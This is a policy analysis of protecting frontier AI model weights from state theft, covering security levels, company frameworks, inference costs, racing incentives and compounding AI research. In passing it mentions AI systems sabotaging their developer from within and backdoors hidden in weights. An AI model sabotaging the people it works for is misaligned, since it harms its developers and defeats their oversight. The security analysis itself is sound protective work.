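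Ladish's argument is mostly about misuse. Palisade's researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, so an owner can't rely on a model to keep behaving well after it is stolen. Ladish also expects thieves to be less trustworthy than most people. A government willing to steal a model under competitive pressure is unlikely to follow its owner's plans for testing and monitoring it. In early 2024 Ladish put most laboratories between SL2 and SL3 and thought that states had probably already stolen weights or other important secrets. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget.

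All of these arguments raise the damage from a theft whose gains fade, and in the worked example that damage could justify strong protection by itself. However, they support moving from SL4 to SL5 less well than they support the earlier steps. Terrorists, criminals and small states account for much of the danger of misuse, and SL3 or SL4 would stop many of them. SL5 is needed only to stop the most capable states, and the strongest of those rivals is about eight months behind. If the gains from theft fade, SL5 mostly protects that lead and prevents whatever damage a reckless government could do in those months. If the gains compound, the lead would be worth much more.

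### Whether security costs the lead it protects

Critics say strict security would slow American companies so much that they would lose the race anyway. Aschenbrenner answered that doing research at 90% of the pace is clearly better than having rivals steal all of it. A single company might lose out to its competitors by accepting a 10% slowdown, but the country gains if every company accepts it. He also expected the government to crack down eventually, and thought a sudden crackdown would slow research far more than gradual tightening.

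The 90% comparison assumes that rivals steal everything without strong protection and nothing with it. Aschenbrenner's conclusion still holds with the odds from the earlier example, a 50% chance of theft at baseline and 20% under strong protection. If a theft wipes out the company's advantage, the company expects to keep 50% of that advantage at baseline and 72% (80% of 90%) under strong protection.

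The argument that strong protection is worth slower research may not hold in a close race. The owner's lead grows by the difference between its pace and its rival's, so a small slowdown can remove much of that growth. Suppose the owner makes 100 points of progress a year at full speed and the rival makes 80 without stealing anything. The owner gains 20 points of lead a year, but only 10 if security slows it by 10%. If it expects to keep half of that gain under baseline protection and 80% under strong protection, it keeps 10 points in the first case and 8 in the second. Aschenbrenner wrote when American research seemed to be far ahead, and his argument is weaker now that the lead is about eight months. It is strong again if security slows research by only a few per cent, or if the rival would make little progress without theft.

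### If SL5 is out of reach

A sceptic could argue that no company will ever reach SL5, because no measures could protect a file in daily use from a leading state's top-priority operation for two years. Supporters concede part of this. Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such operations, and they list unsolved problems, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough and whether anyone can reliably detect hostile material hidden in training data. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority, and that getting the chance below 10% would take something like a government project. The security professionals Dean (2025) polled for *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, mostly agreed that companies would need government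 help.

Even a company that reached its target security level could still face a substantial risk of theft over time. Dean counts a company as secure at a given level if it has a 95% chance of withstanding that class of attacker for two months. If the risk stays the same and each two-month period is independent, the company has only about a 54% chance of holding out for two years.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is the best evidence that SL5 is achievable. It argues that companies or governments can use existing technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. These facilities would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. They would suit a government using a finished model for sensitive work much better than an AI laboratory, whose researchers constantly change their software and need to test and retrain the model.

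The more general reply is that imperfect protection still makes theft more expensive. According to Ladish, leading states can break into almost any target, but each attempt takes resources. An attacker who uses an unknown software flaw may expose it, and a replacement can cost millions of dollars, so even rich states have to choose their targets. Aschenbrenner thought companies only needed to stay ahead of the effort China was actually making, which in 2024 was well below its maximum. Nevo expects the measures on the way to SL5 to stop the overwhelming majority of attackers, whether or not they stop the best.

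Other specialists would deter theft partly by threatening consequences. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible measures. The group ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, ahead of any hardware for protecting weights. It judged a shared library of security tools and guidance most cost-effective. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that several of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, but neither top choice obviously promotes the company's services.

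Making theft more expensive will deter a state that has other targets. It will do less against one that has made the model its top priority, because the strongest attackers RAND describes can spend $1 billion on a single operation, and a model that automates research could be worth far more than that. Partial protection could still delay such a state, which is useful because models become outdated. If a rival is eight months behind and the owner prevents it from stealing a model for eight months, the rival will by then have built one about as good. But the owner would have to do this for each new model, and a single early theft would give the thief the head start that the protection was meant to prevent.

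## The case for raising protection in steps

Supporters of SL5 want it ready before a model that can automate research exists. Others would raise protection in steps as models become more capable. A company that does this avoids slowing its research to guard models that no state would try to steal, and at each step it can start with the measures that prevent the most theft for the least delay. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic made the general argument that safeguards should be proportional to a model's risks so that they don't hold back progress unnecessarily.

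Raising protection in steps works only if the company notices that a model has become worth a state's effort to steal and finishes the new protection before the thief succeeds.

### Guarding the weights first

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued for protecting model weights first in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He uses "security doomers" to mean people who think that companies can't protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

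Brundage accepts much of their evidence. When a company restricts who can see its work, fewer people can help solve each problem. Requiring security clearances for everyone isn't workable because many key researchers are foreign citizens. No leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a company whose security halved its pace would soon fall behind.

These are good reasons not to lock up everything, but Brundage thinks weights are different because the file is large and hardly anyone needs direct access to it. Even a company's own researchers mostly send a model questions and read its answers. A company can therefore keep the weights inside a data centre and limit how fast data leaves without disrupting most work. Techniques for building models are harder to protect because an employee can pass one on in a sentence or two, and researchers need to discuss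 them all the time. Brundage would protect some of them for a while but doubts that protecting most of them is practical.

A limit on how fast data leaves can be very effective. A model with a trillion parameters is about two terabytes, and copying it would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second but six months at one megabit per second. But the limit has to leave room for legitimate use. If the model writes a trillion tokens a day, it sends out roughly four terabytes of text, twice the size of its weights, and a thief who disguised the weights as 1% of that traffic would have them in 50 days. Brundage's plan therefore also restricts what kind of data can leave. It would let through only approved types of query and response, up to a daily volume, and anything else would trigger a review.

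Brundage compares weights to the private keys that secure internet traffic, which companies use constantly and rarely lose. The comparison is encouraging, but weights are somewhat harder to protect. A key is tiny and used for one fixed operation, so a simple sealed device can hold it, while a large model runs across many chips and its developers keep changing the software around it.

Guarding only the weights also leaves algorithmic secrets unprotected. In *Security*, a 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said these secrets are much harder to secure than weights because they can be a couple of lines of code. Brundage answers that a technique is valuable only to someone with the chips to use it, and that what matters in the end is who has the best weights. His argument is stronger for a model that can automate research than for an ordinary one, because whoever steals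 the model can use it to rediscover the techniques. A rival with plenty of chips could still use stolen techniques to train a similar model, but that would take longer than stealing the weights.

Brundage would apply the tightest measures to only a few models and let the company choose how much convenience to give up for each. Much of the early work would hardly slow research. For example, governments could fund confidential computing (hardware that keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it), which at the time couldn't handle production-size models. They could also pay for shared software that lets staff use and adjust a model without being able to copy it. If several companies share the results, each pays less.

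### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links weight security to how much AI research a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind rules below may therefore have changed since publication.

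| Company and version | When the rule applies | Weight security | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress and further acceleration looks likely | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI gives every researcher the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's own "High" standard | Commitment, with an exception |
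| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Not yet defined; OpenAI would halt development until it was | Commitment, with an exception |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | About SL3 | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | About SL4 | Recommendation |

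OpenAI's exception lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm beforehand that the risks had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly.

None of these rules requires SL5, although a state might well make stealing a research-automating model one of its top priorities. Anthropic does recommend protection that matches the strongest plausible attackers who aren't under a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies under such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

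Anthropic's plan for when it crosses the threshold commits the company to completing ambitious security research projects, keeping central logs of all critical AI development, and having AI search those logs for attackers and suspicious insiders. The plan doesn't specify a security level. These measures would make a theft easier to notice, but how much they would do to prevent one depends on what the research projects produce.

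The threshold is also harder to meet than it looks. Anthropic wants it to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". In July 2026 it clarified that the threshold wouldn't count as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. This makes the threshold close to a test of whether gains compound. A model below it could still be extremely useful to a rival eight months behind, so a company that waits for this threshold may leave a very valuable model at baseline protection.

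### How the promises changed

Anthropic's rules used to be stricter on this point. From March 2025 it had two thresholds for AI research. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher required its ASL-3 security standard. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress required at least ASL-4, which Anthropic said would protect against theft by states. Anthropic expected that such a model might need even stronger security. It had also committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

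Two months later, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers. It reasoned that only a few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at the lower research threshold was AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which didn't generally depend on anyone stealing weights. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model whose main value to a thief is the research it can do.

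The larger change came in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research centre GovAI, compares the old and new policies. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but moved SL4 from its own future commitments to its recommendations for the industry and dropped its promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

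Williams and Freund mostly accepted this reasoning, and on balance preferred an honest policy to promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They pointed out that the old commitments had always had an escape clause in case competitors didn't adopt similar safeguards. They also noted Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive measures or a pause. Any company that raises protection in steps and judges its own models has the same conflict of interest. Williams and Freund were most concerned at first that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports and public goals that came with them.

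Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risks are contained. It will do the same if all its competitors have strong safeguards and it needs time to match them. Neither condition is easy to meet while several companies have similar models, so the company is back to relying on its own judgement when the model becomes most attractive to steal.

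The original version of Google's framework, from May 2024, described several levels of security without assigning them to particular abilities. In February 2025 Google matched the levels to its thresholds for AI abilities and gave the highest level to AI that can automate AI research. But these levels are recommendations, and Google has argued that one company's security achieves much less if others don't adopt similar measures.

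### The first crossing

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the documents for the company's stock market listing. In a version amended on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold. By 10 November it had concluded that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, though it didn't think any current model was enough.

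Anyone relying on public documents therefore had about eight days' notice. The company's own staff presumably saw it coming sooner, but they weren't sure either. In August Anthropic had estimated that the speed-up was below the threshold of double. According to Zinner, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. If they had, Anthropic recognised it almost four months late.

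Better tests won't remove this difficulty, because progress is visible only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, and that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Its policy now allows for expected progress, which helps with the delay but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, since Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts from METR's public assessment.

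The crossing did not automatically increase weight security, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Under the 2025 policy, a very similar finding would have required protection against theft by states. The company's reviewers had placed its security at or just below SL3.

### How long stronger protection takes

In May 2025 Thiergart said that the SL5 Task Force, then about 40 people, aimed to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. Thiergart thought they needed it in one to two years, and said the effort was probably about three years late. The Task Force's later target of 2028 or 2029 is no sooner. SL5 also requires the government, cloud companies and AI laboratories to work together, whereas Thiergart thought companies could reach up to SL4 without such coordination.

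Anthropic's record gives some idea of how long the lower levels take. It first described ASL-3 in September 2023 and put it into effect 20 months later, in May 2025. That work included filters against misuse as well as security, so the 20 months are only a rough guide to how long the security took. The Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) sets a date of 1 July 2027 for the company's next big round of security improvements. Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of these improvements, and it doesn't claim that they would amount to SL4.

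Isolated networks will take longer. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that they were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It had been planning a small prototype of a research environment under extreme security, to find out how much the restrictions would slow work down. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on general security improvements. It reasoned that security depends on the weakest link, and that fixing many ordinary weaknesses would help more in the short run.

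That was a sensible use of the step-by-step approach, but it also shows the risk. General hardening nearly always offers a better return this quarter than an isolated network that might be ready in two years, so a company that always takes the best immediate return will keep postponing the network. By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and explored which systems would take longest to change, but had done little on physical security. It planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments in the near future.

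On these figures, a company near SL3 would probably need at least a year to reach SL4 and at least two to reach SL5. A threshold gives months of warning at best. In October Anthropic's roadmap still described automated research as plausible "as soon as early 2027", before the company's main security goal is due. A company that starts building stronger protection at the threshold would therefore spend a long time with only baseline protection for a model that can automate research.

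### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied when to delay an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. Development is permanent, while preserving the area this year leaves open the option of developing it next year. Even a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes should therefore develop it only if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs by enough to make up for the lost chance to learn more before choosing.

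Dixit and Pindyck illustrate the same idea with numbers in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A factory costs $1,600 and makes one product a year forever. The product sells for $200 now, and next year its price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building the factory today is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773. Waiting gives up the first year's sale but avoids the risk of owning a factory worth less than it cost.

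A company that adopts strong protection can't recover the money or the months of slower research if gains turn out to fade. That is a reason to wait, but the company can't recover stolen weights either, so there is also a reason to act early. Waiting is more valuable when, before any theft, the company will learn something that could change its decision.

### Paying for preparation

A company can prepare by listing the controls it will need, testing how its researchers work on an isolated network, designing the buildings and asking chip makers for the security features it wants. It keeps most of its research speed and can install the remaining controls faster when it has to.

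In this invented example, installing strong protection takes 36 months without preparation and 6 months with it. Preparation costs 2. The company starts installing when it recognises that a model can automate research, and until it finishes there is a 1% chance of theft each month. There is a 10% chance that gains compound, in which case a theft does damage of 1,000. For simplicity, a theft does no damage if gains fade, and finished protection always works.

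The chance of a theft during the installation is

- 1 − 0.99³⁶ = 30.4% without preparation
- 1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9% with preparation

Preparation lowers the chance of theft by 24.5 percentage points. Multiplied by the damage of 1,000 and the 10% chance of compounding, that is an expected saving of about 24.5, for a cost of 2. Preparation breaks even when the chance of compounding is 2 ÷ 245, or about 0.8%.

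The assumed monthly risk of 1% is not pessimistic, since Dean's standard for calling a company secure allows about 2.5% a month. The result also holds if the other numbers change quite a lot.

| Change to the example | Expected loss avoided | Break-even chance of compounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 0.8% |
| Monthly chance of theft is 3% | 49.9 | 0.4% |
| Company recognises the threshold six months late | 23.1 | 0.9% |
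| Threshold gives 12 months' warning before the model exists | 21.4 | 0.9% |
| Threshold gives 30 months' warning | 5.9 | 3.4% |
| Preparation cuts installation only to 24 months | 8.9 | 2.2% |
| Preparation costs 20 | 24.5 | 8.2% |

Preparation would be worth nothing if the warning period were as long as installation takes (36 months here), but nobody expects that much warning. Late recognition hardly changes how much preparation saves, but it nearly doubles the loss that remains, from 5.9 to 11.4, because the prepared company is exposed for a year instead of six months.

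The company could also start installing strong protection today, an option the example has left out so far. Suppose the model will arrive in exactly 36 months, full installation costs 10 whenever the company does it, and the company will learn on the day the model arrives whether gains compound. If it installs now, it pays 10 and is protected in time. If it only prepares, it pays 2 now, and if gains turn out to compound, it pays another 10 and is exposed for six months. If it does nothing until the model arrives, it pays nothing unless gains compound, in which case it pays 10 and is exposed for three years.

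| Chance that gains compound | Install now | Prepare, then decide | Do nothing until the model arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 10 | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 8.9 | 31.4 |
| 30% | 10 | 22.6 | 94.1 |

Each entry is the average total cost of protection and theft. Preparing is cheapest when the chance of compounding is between about 0.8% and 12%. Below that range the company should wait, and above it the company should start installing immediately because the six months of exposure would cost too much. Someone who thinks compounding is fairly likely has good reason to support early SL5, even after allowing for the value of waiting.

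This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the company learns the answer on the day the model arrives. Anthropic and METR had months of detailed internal data and still couldn't agree whether progress had doubled, which is an easier question than whether the gains will keep compounding. If the company is still unsure when the model arrives, it will probably install strong protection anyway, because the possible loss is so large. It then pays the full 10 plus 2 for preparation, and also bears the risk of six months' exposure, so it would have done better to install strong protection at the start.

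Falling prices can restore part of the case for waiting. Suppose shared research of the kind Brundage wants halved the later cost of installation to 5. Preparing first would then be cheaper than installing now as long as the chance of compounding was below about 5%, even if the company learned nothing in the meantime.

A company could also begin at an earlier warning sign. Anthropic has suggested adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger lighter versions of its safeguards. With such a threshold, a company could start slow work, such as setting up isolated networks and secure chips, while the model is still only a good assistant. Models that never become dangerous would trigger it more often, but a false alarm would cost the company only what it spent on preparing.

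## The case against heavy spending

Supporters of early SL5 and of gradual protection agree that a model that can automate research will need strong protection, and disagree mostly about when to pay for it. Some critics doubt that it is ever worth the price. They argue that it would cripple the owner, guard something of little value, speed up the race between states, or hide AI projects from people who need to watch them.

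### Security that stops the company

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls security against a superpower implausible. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme effort and would drive away the people who make American companies competitive. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of these companies, so the clearance problem that Brundage raised is large. Researchers who stayed would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues would defend the weights against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not against the most capable states.

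Sceptics with experience of formal security work doubt that companies would adopt measures as strict as SL5. When they have told an organisation that only one measure gives the assurance it wants, it has often refused, installed something much weaker and treated it as equivalent. They think a company that did comply would slow down so much that it lost its lead to competitors that didn't. They would rather limit the damage after a theft, but they doubt companies will do that either, because it means admitting that prevention will probably fail.

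A 2026 joint statement, backed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among others and reprinted by Jack Clark of Anthropic, described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

A government could impose the same rules on every American company, which would solve the problem between them but not the problem with China. The better reply is that a company can restrict access to a few files without restricting how all its researchers work, as Brundage proposed. The objection is therefore strong against SL5 for a whole laboratory and much weaker against SL4 for the weights. The worry about talent should also shrink over time, since a company whose model does most of the research can more easily do without some of its staff. But the isolated sites have to be built while the company still depends on those people.

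### What a thief still has to pay

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that stolen weights may be worth less than they seem. A company can make a model more capable by using more computation in training or by letting the model compute for longer on each question. A thief gets the results of training without paying for it, but still has to pay for the computation behind each answer (inference).

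Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rough formula for the computation a model uses over its lifetime. Leaving out the later stages of training, it is

N × D + d × N × I

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, d is the number of answers the model gives and I is the number of tokens per answer. For a model of GPT-4's size, Ord suggests a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. A thief avoids only the first term. The table uses Ord's figures to work out how much of the total that is.

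| Answers the thief wants | Saved at 1,000 tokens per answer | Saved at 100,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 million | 99% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 1% |

The argument applies well to research because a research programme needs many answers. If each answer takes a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model. A thief with enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers could then run only 100.

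The conclusion depends on Ord's assumption that training stays at about GPT-4's level while inference grows a hundredfold. A theft then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4, which was falling about fourfold a year. The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), raises the assumed training level to about GPT-5's and says that the value of securing weights falls "somewhat". It also warns that a thief who wants excellent answers to a few questions, for example about biological weapons, hardly notices the running costs.

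The condition holds only partly for the models of 2026. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* supports it, estimating that OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 per hour of human work replaced on the longest tasks it could manage, against $120 for a human engineer. Ord cautioned that the sample was small and that the prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* argues that a model isn't an example of inference scaling if it costs more only because it does a bigger job, at the same fraction of what a human would be paid for it.

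Training is also still a large expense. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Company spending breakdown* that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computation for training and research in 2025, and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. A thief who takes the finished weights avoids the larger cost. Ord wrote in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* that an appreciable slowdown was more likely in 2027 or later than in 2026.

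If training still matters, stealing better weights also saves running costs. Under Ord's rule of thumb, ten times as much inference is worth about five times as much training, so a rival whose own model had a tenth of the stolen model's training computation would need about 27 times as much inference to match it. The stolen model is larger and costs about three times as much to run per token, so the rival's own model would still be roughly eight times as expensive for the same work. This saving gives a rival with few chips more reason to steal.

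Running costs for a given level of ability also fall, by very roughly five- to tenfold a year according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, and by December a newer one needed about 5 million. Much of the decline comes from smaller or more concise models, which a thief wouldn't get with the stolen file but could train using the stolen model's answers. The same trend makes the stolen model obsolete sooner.

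Ord's argument reverses if companies use the extra inference during training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by using long searches to find better moves, training its network to choose those moves without searching, and repeating the process. The finished network played at a professional level even without search. Someone who stole it would have gained the results of millions of games' worth of computation without having to repeat it. Ord thought language models might improve in the same way, but noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had been seen to succeed.

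### Whether security makes a race worse

*Peter Jordan's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the consensus that better security is good. Jordan argues that if anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and only philanthropists would pay for it. If nobody could steal one, companies and states would have a strong incentive to race, because whoever built advanced AI first could dominate everyone else. On this argument, each step towards better security makes racing more attractive.

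*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* adds that a country has more to fear from falling behind when security is good, because it has less hope of catching up by stealing models. The post doesn't claim that security does more harm than good.

Jordan noticed a problem with the argument. It implied that investors should have refused to pay for the leading companies' models, since states could almost certainly steal them, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. The puzzle has grown since then. Anthropic has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), even though its weights are at baseline protection.

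One explanation is that a foreign thief can't easily take a company's customers or data centres, which produce most of the revenue. Investors may also think theft is unlikely, since no such theft is publicly known. A third explanation, from Ord's argument, is that a thief who has to pay high running costs can't undercut the owner by much. But if that is right, theft doesn't remove the reward for building the model, and Jordan's argument depends on the assumption that it does.

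States care less about revenue, so Jordan's argument could still apply to them. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 more to a government than losing it, and theft removes that advantage. With the earlier odds of theft, winning is worth 50 on average under baseline protection and 80 under strong protection. If racing costs 10, the government races in both cases. Strong protection changes its decision only if racing costs between 50 and 80.

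Governments probably aren't in that range. In the payoffs that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses to argue for cooperation, a country that races alone gains nothing over mutual restraint, while the country left behind gets zero. Fear of being left behind is then enough to keep both countries racing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this fear to be strong enough for officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of their AI. If states race anyway, strong security adds a little to their incentive to race, while a theft narrows the gap between them, which Gekker and colleagues think would make the race worse.

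Jordan set misuse aside, and acknowledged that anyone mainly worried about it has a much better case for security.

### Secrecy and agreements

Strong security usually makes an AI project harder for outsiders to monitor. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ask whether some kinds of security are bad for this reason. They want countries to build the means to halt dangerous AI development together. Rivals won't trust an agreement to do this if they suspect each other of running hidden projects.

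Another argument against heavy spending applies to a world in which states restrain each other by threatening sabotage. That would require security good enough to stop terrorists and criminals but weak enough for states to watch and interfere with each other's projects. The leading American companies have roughly this level of protection now.

Barnett and Scher pose this as an open question, and elsewhere in the agenda they say AI projects need to withstand theft by states. Weak security is a poor way to create transparency because an intruder who can read a company's plans may be able to copy its weights too. Stolen copies also undermine agreements. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might have to delete models capable of automating research, and say verifying the deletion looks difficult. Verification would be harder still if a third country might have an undeclared copy.

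Governments can let rivals and the public learn about a project without giving them the model's weights. They could track where AI chips are, allow inspections, or agree not to put data centres in bunkers and submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that examine a site's code and report only whether it complies, although they call the idea speculative. Ord recommends that companies publicly disclose what their best systems can do and how they plan to improve them. Isolated buildings and closed supply chains make inspection harder, so a government that plans to negotiate should allow for inspectors when it designs its sites.

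### Deterrence alongside locks

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence for the threat they think security can't stop. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to disable its project. The rivals could start by covertly corrupting its training runs, then attack its power or cooling systems with malware, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Burying a data centre wouldn't help much, because an underground one could take three to five times as long to build and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

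This threat differs from the one that Gekker's group ranked first, which would punish the theft itself. Hendrycks and colleagues even list stealing weights among the covert steps a state might take against a rival. Their threat reduces the damage from a theft, because a state that used a stolen model in a bid for dominance would risk losing its data centres. Under a cheaper proposal that targets theft directly, companies could announce, truthfully or not, that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, so that a thief couldn't trust the stolen model.

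The break-even formula can show how far deterrence could replace strong protection. Suppose that, in the worked example, a successful threat of sabotage cuts the damage from a compounding theft from 1,000 to 100. If the threat always worked, the break-even probability would rise from 1.4% to 17%, and many people could reasonably decline strong protection. If it worked half the time, the break-even probability would be only 2.5%. The threat would have to work about 94% of the time to raise the break-even probability to 10%.

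That is a lot to expect from an untried policy. Barnett and Scher point out that states would have to detect a dangerous project, have a way to disable it and be willing to do so in peacetime. Repeated sabotage might also stop working as each side repairs its weaknesses. Deterrence is a sensible addition to security but, on these numbers, a poor replacement for it.

### If the thief's gains compound

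The objection that security slows the owner still holds when compounding is included, but only if the delay does nearly as much harm as the thefts that strong protection would prevent, as it does in the earlier calculation.

Ord's argument is much weaker here. Suppose software improvements double the work each chip can do every three months. After seven doublings, or 21 months, the thief has more than made up for a hundredfold running cost. If each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before, this takes about 12 months. A thief with few chips would get through the early doublings more slowly, so running costs would give the owner some time, but the thief would be using the model to remove those costs.

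Jordan's argument changes few decisions in this world, because a lead that keeps growing is worth racing for even if there is a good chance of losing it to theft. But a government that expects to fall behind for good still has more reason to attack the data centre if it can't steal the model.

Compounding AI progress makes transparency more urgent, since Barnett and Scher expect that a state with AI that automates research could break an agreement very quickly, even with limited computing power. But that speed also makes an undeclared stolen copy more dangerous, so it is better to provide transparency by opening sites to inspectors than by leaving the weights easy to steal. The faster pace weakens deterrence most, because a state that needs six months to discover a rival's project and agree on a response can't deter a thief who needs only four months to pull ahead.

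## Whether a stolen research model's gains compound or fade

How quickly a thief could pull ahead depends on whether gains compound or fade when AI does AI research. In a standard economic model of research, each advance adds to what people know but also makes the next advance harder to find. Applied to AI, the model gives a simple test of whether gains compound, but nobody has a good measurement of the number the test relies on.

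### The growth model

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply the economists' model to AI. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Let A stand for the quality of a laboratory's software. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model. A grows at the rate

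growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

E is research effort (the number of researchers, human or AI), and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when effort rises. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

Suppose software improves at a steady rate while the number of researchers keeps growing. The rate can stay steady only if E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, so each time effort (E) doubles, software (A) doubles λ ÷ β times. That ratio is the returns parameter, r. If effort doubled five times while software doubled six times, r would be 1.2.

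Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles too. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β (r above 1), each doubling comes sooner than the last and the gains compound. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the gains fade. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant.

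In the example below, β is 1 and the first doubling takes three months. The table shows how many months each later doubling takes.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Third | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Tenth | 19.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about 23 months. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues estimate the recent pace of software progress at roughly one doubling every 4.5 months, so the automated laboratory is back to about that pace by the third doubling. By then it is only about two months ahead of a laboratory that never sped up.

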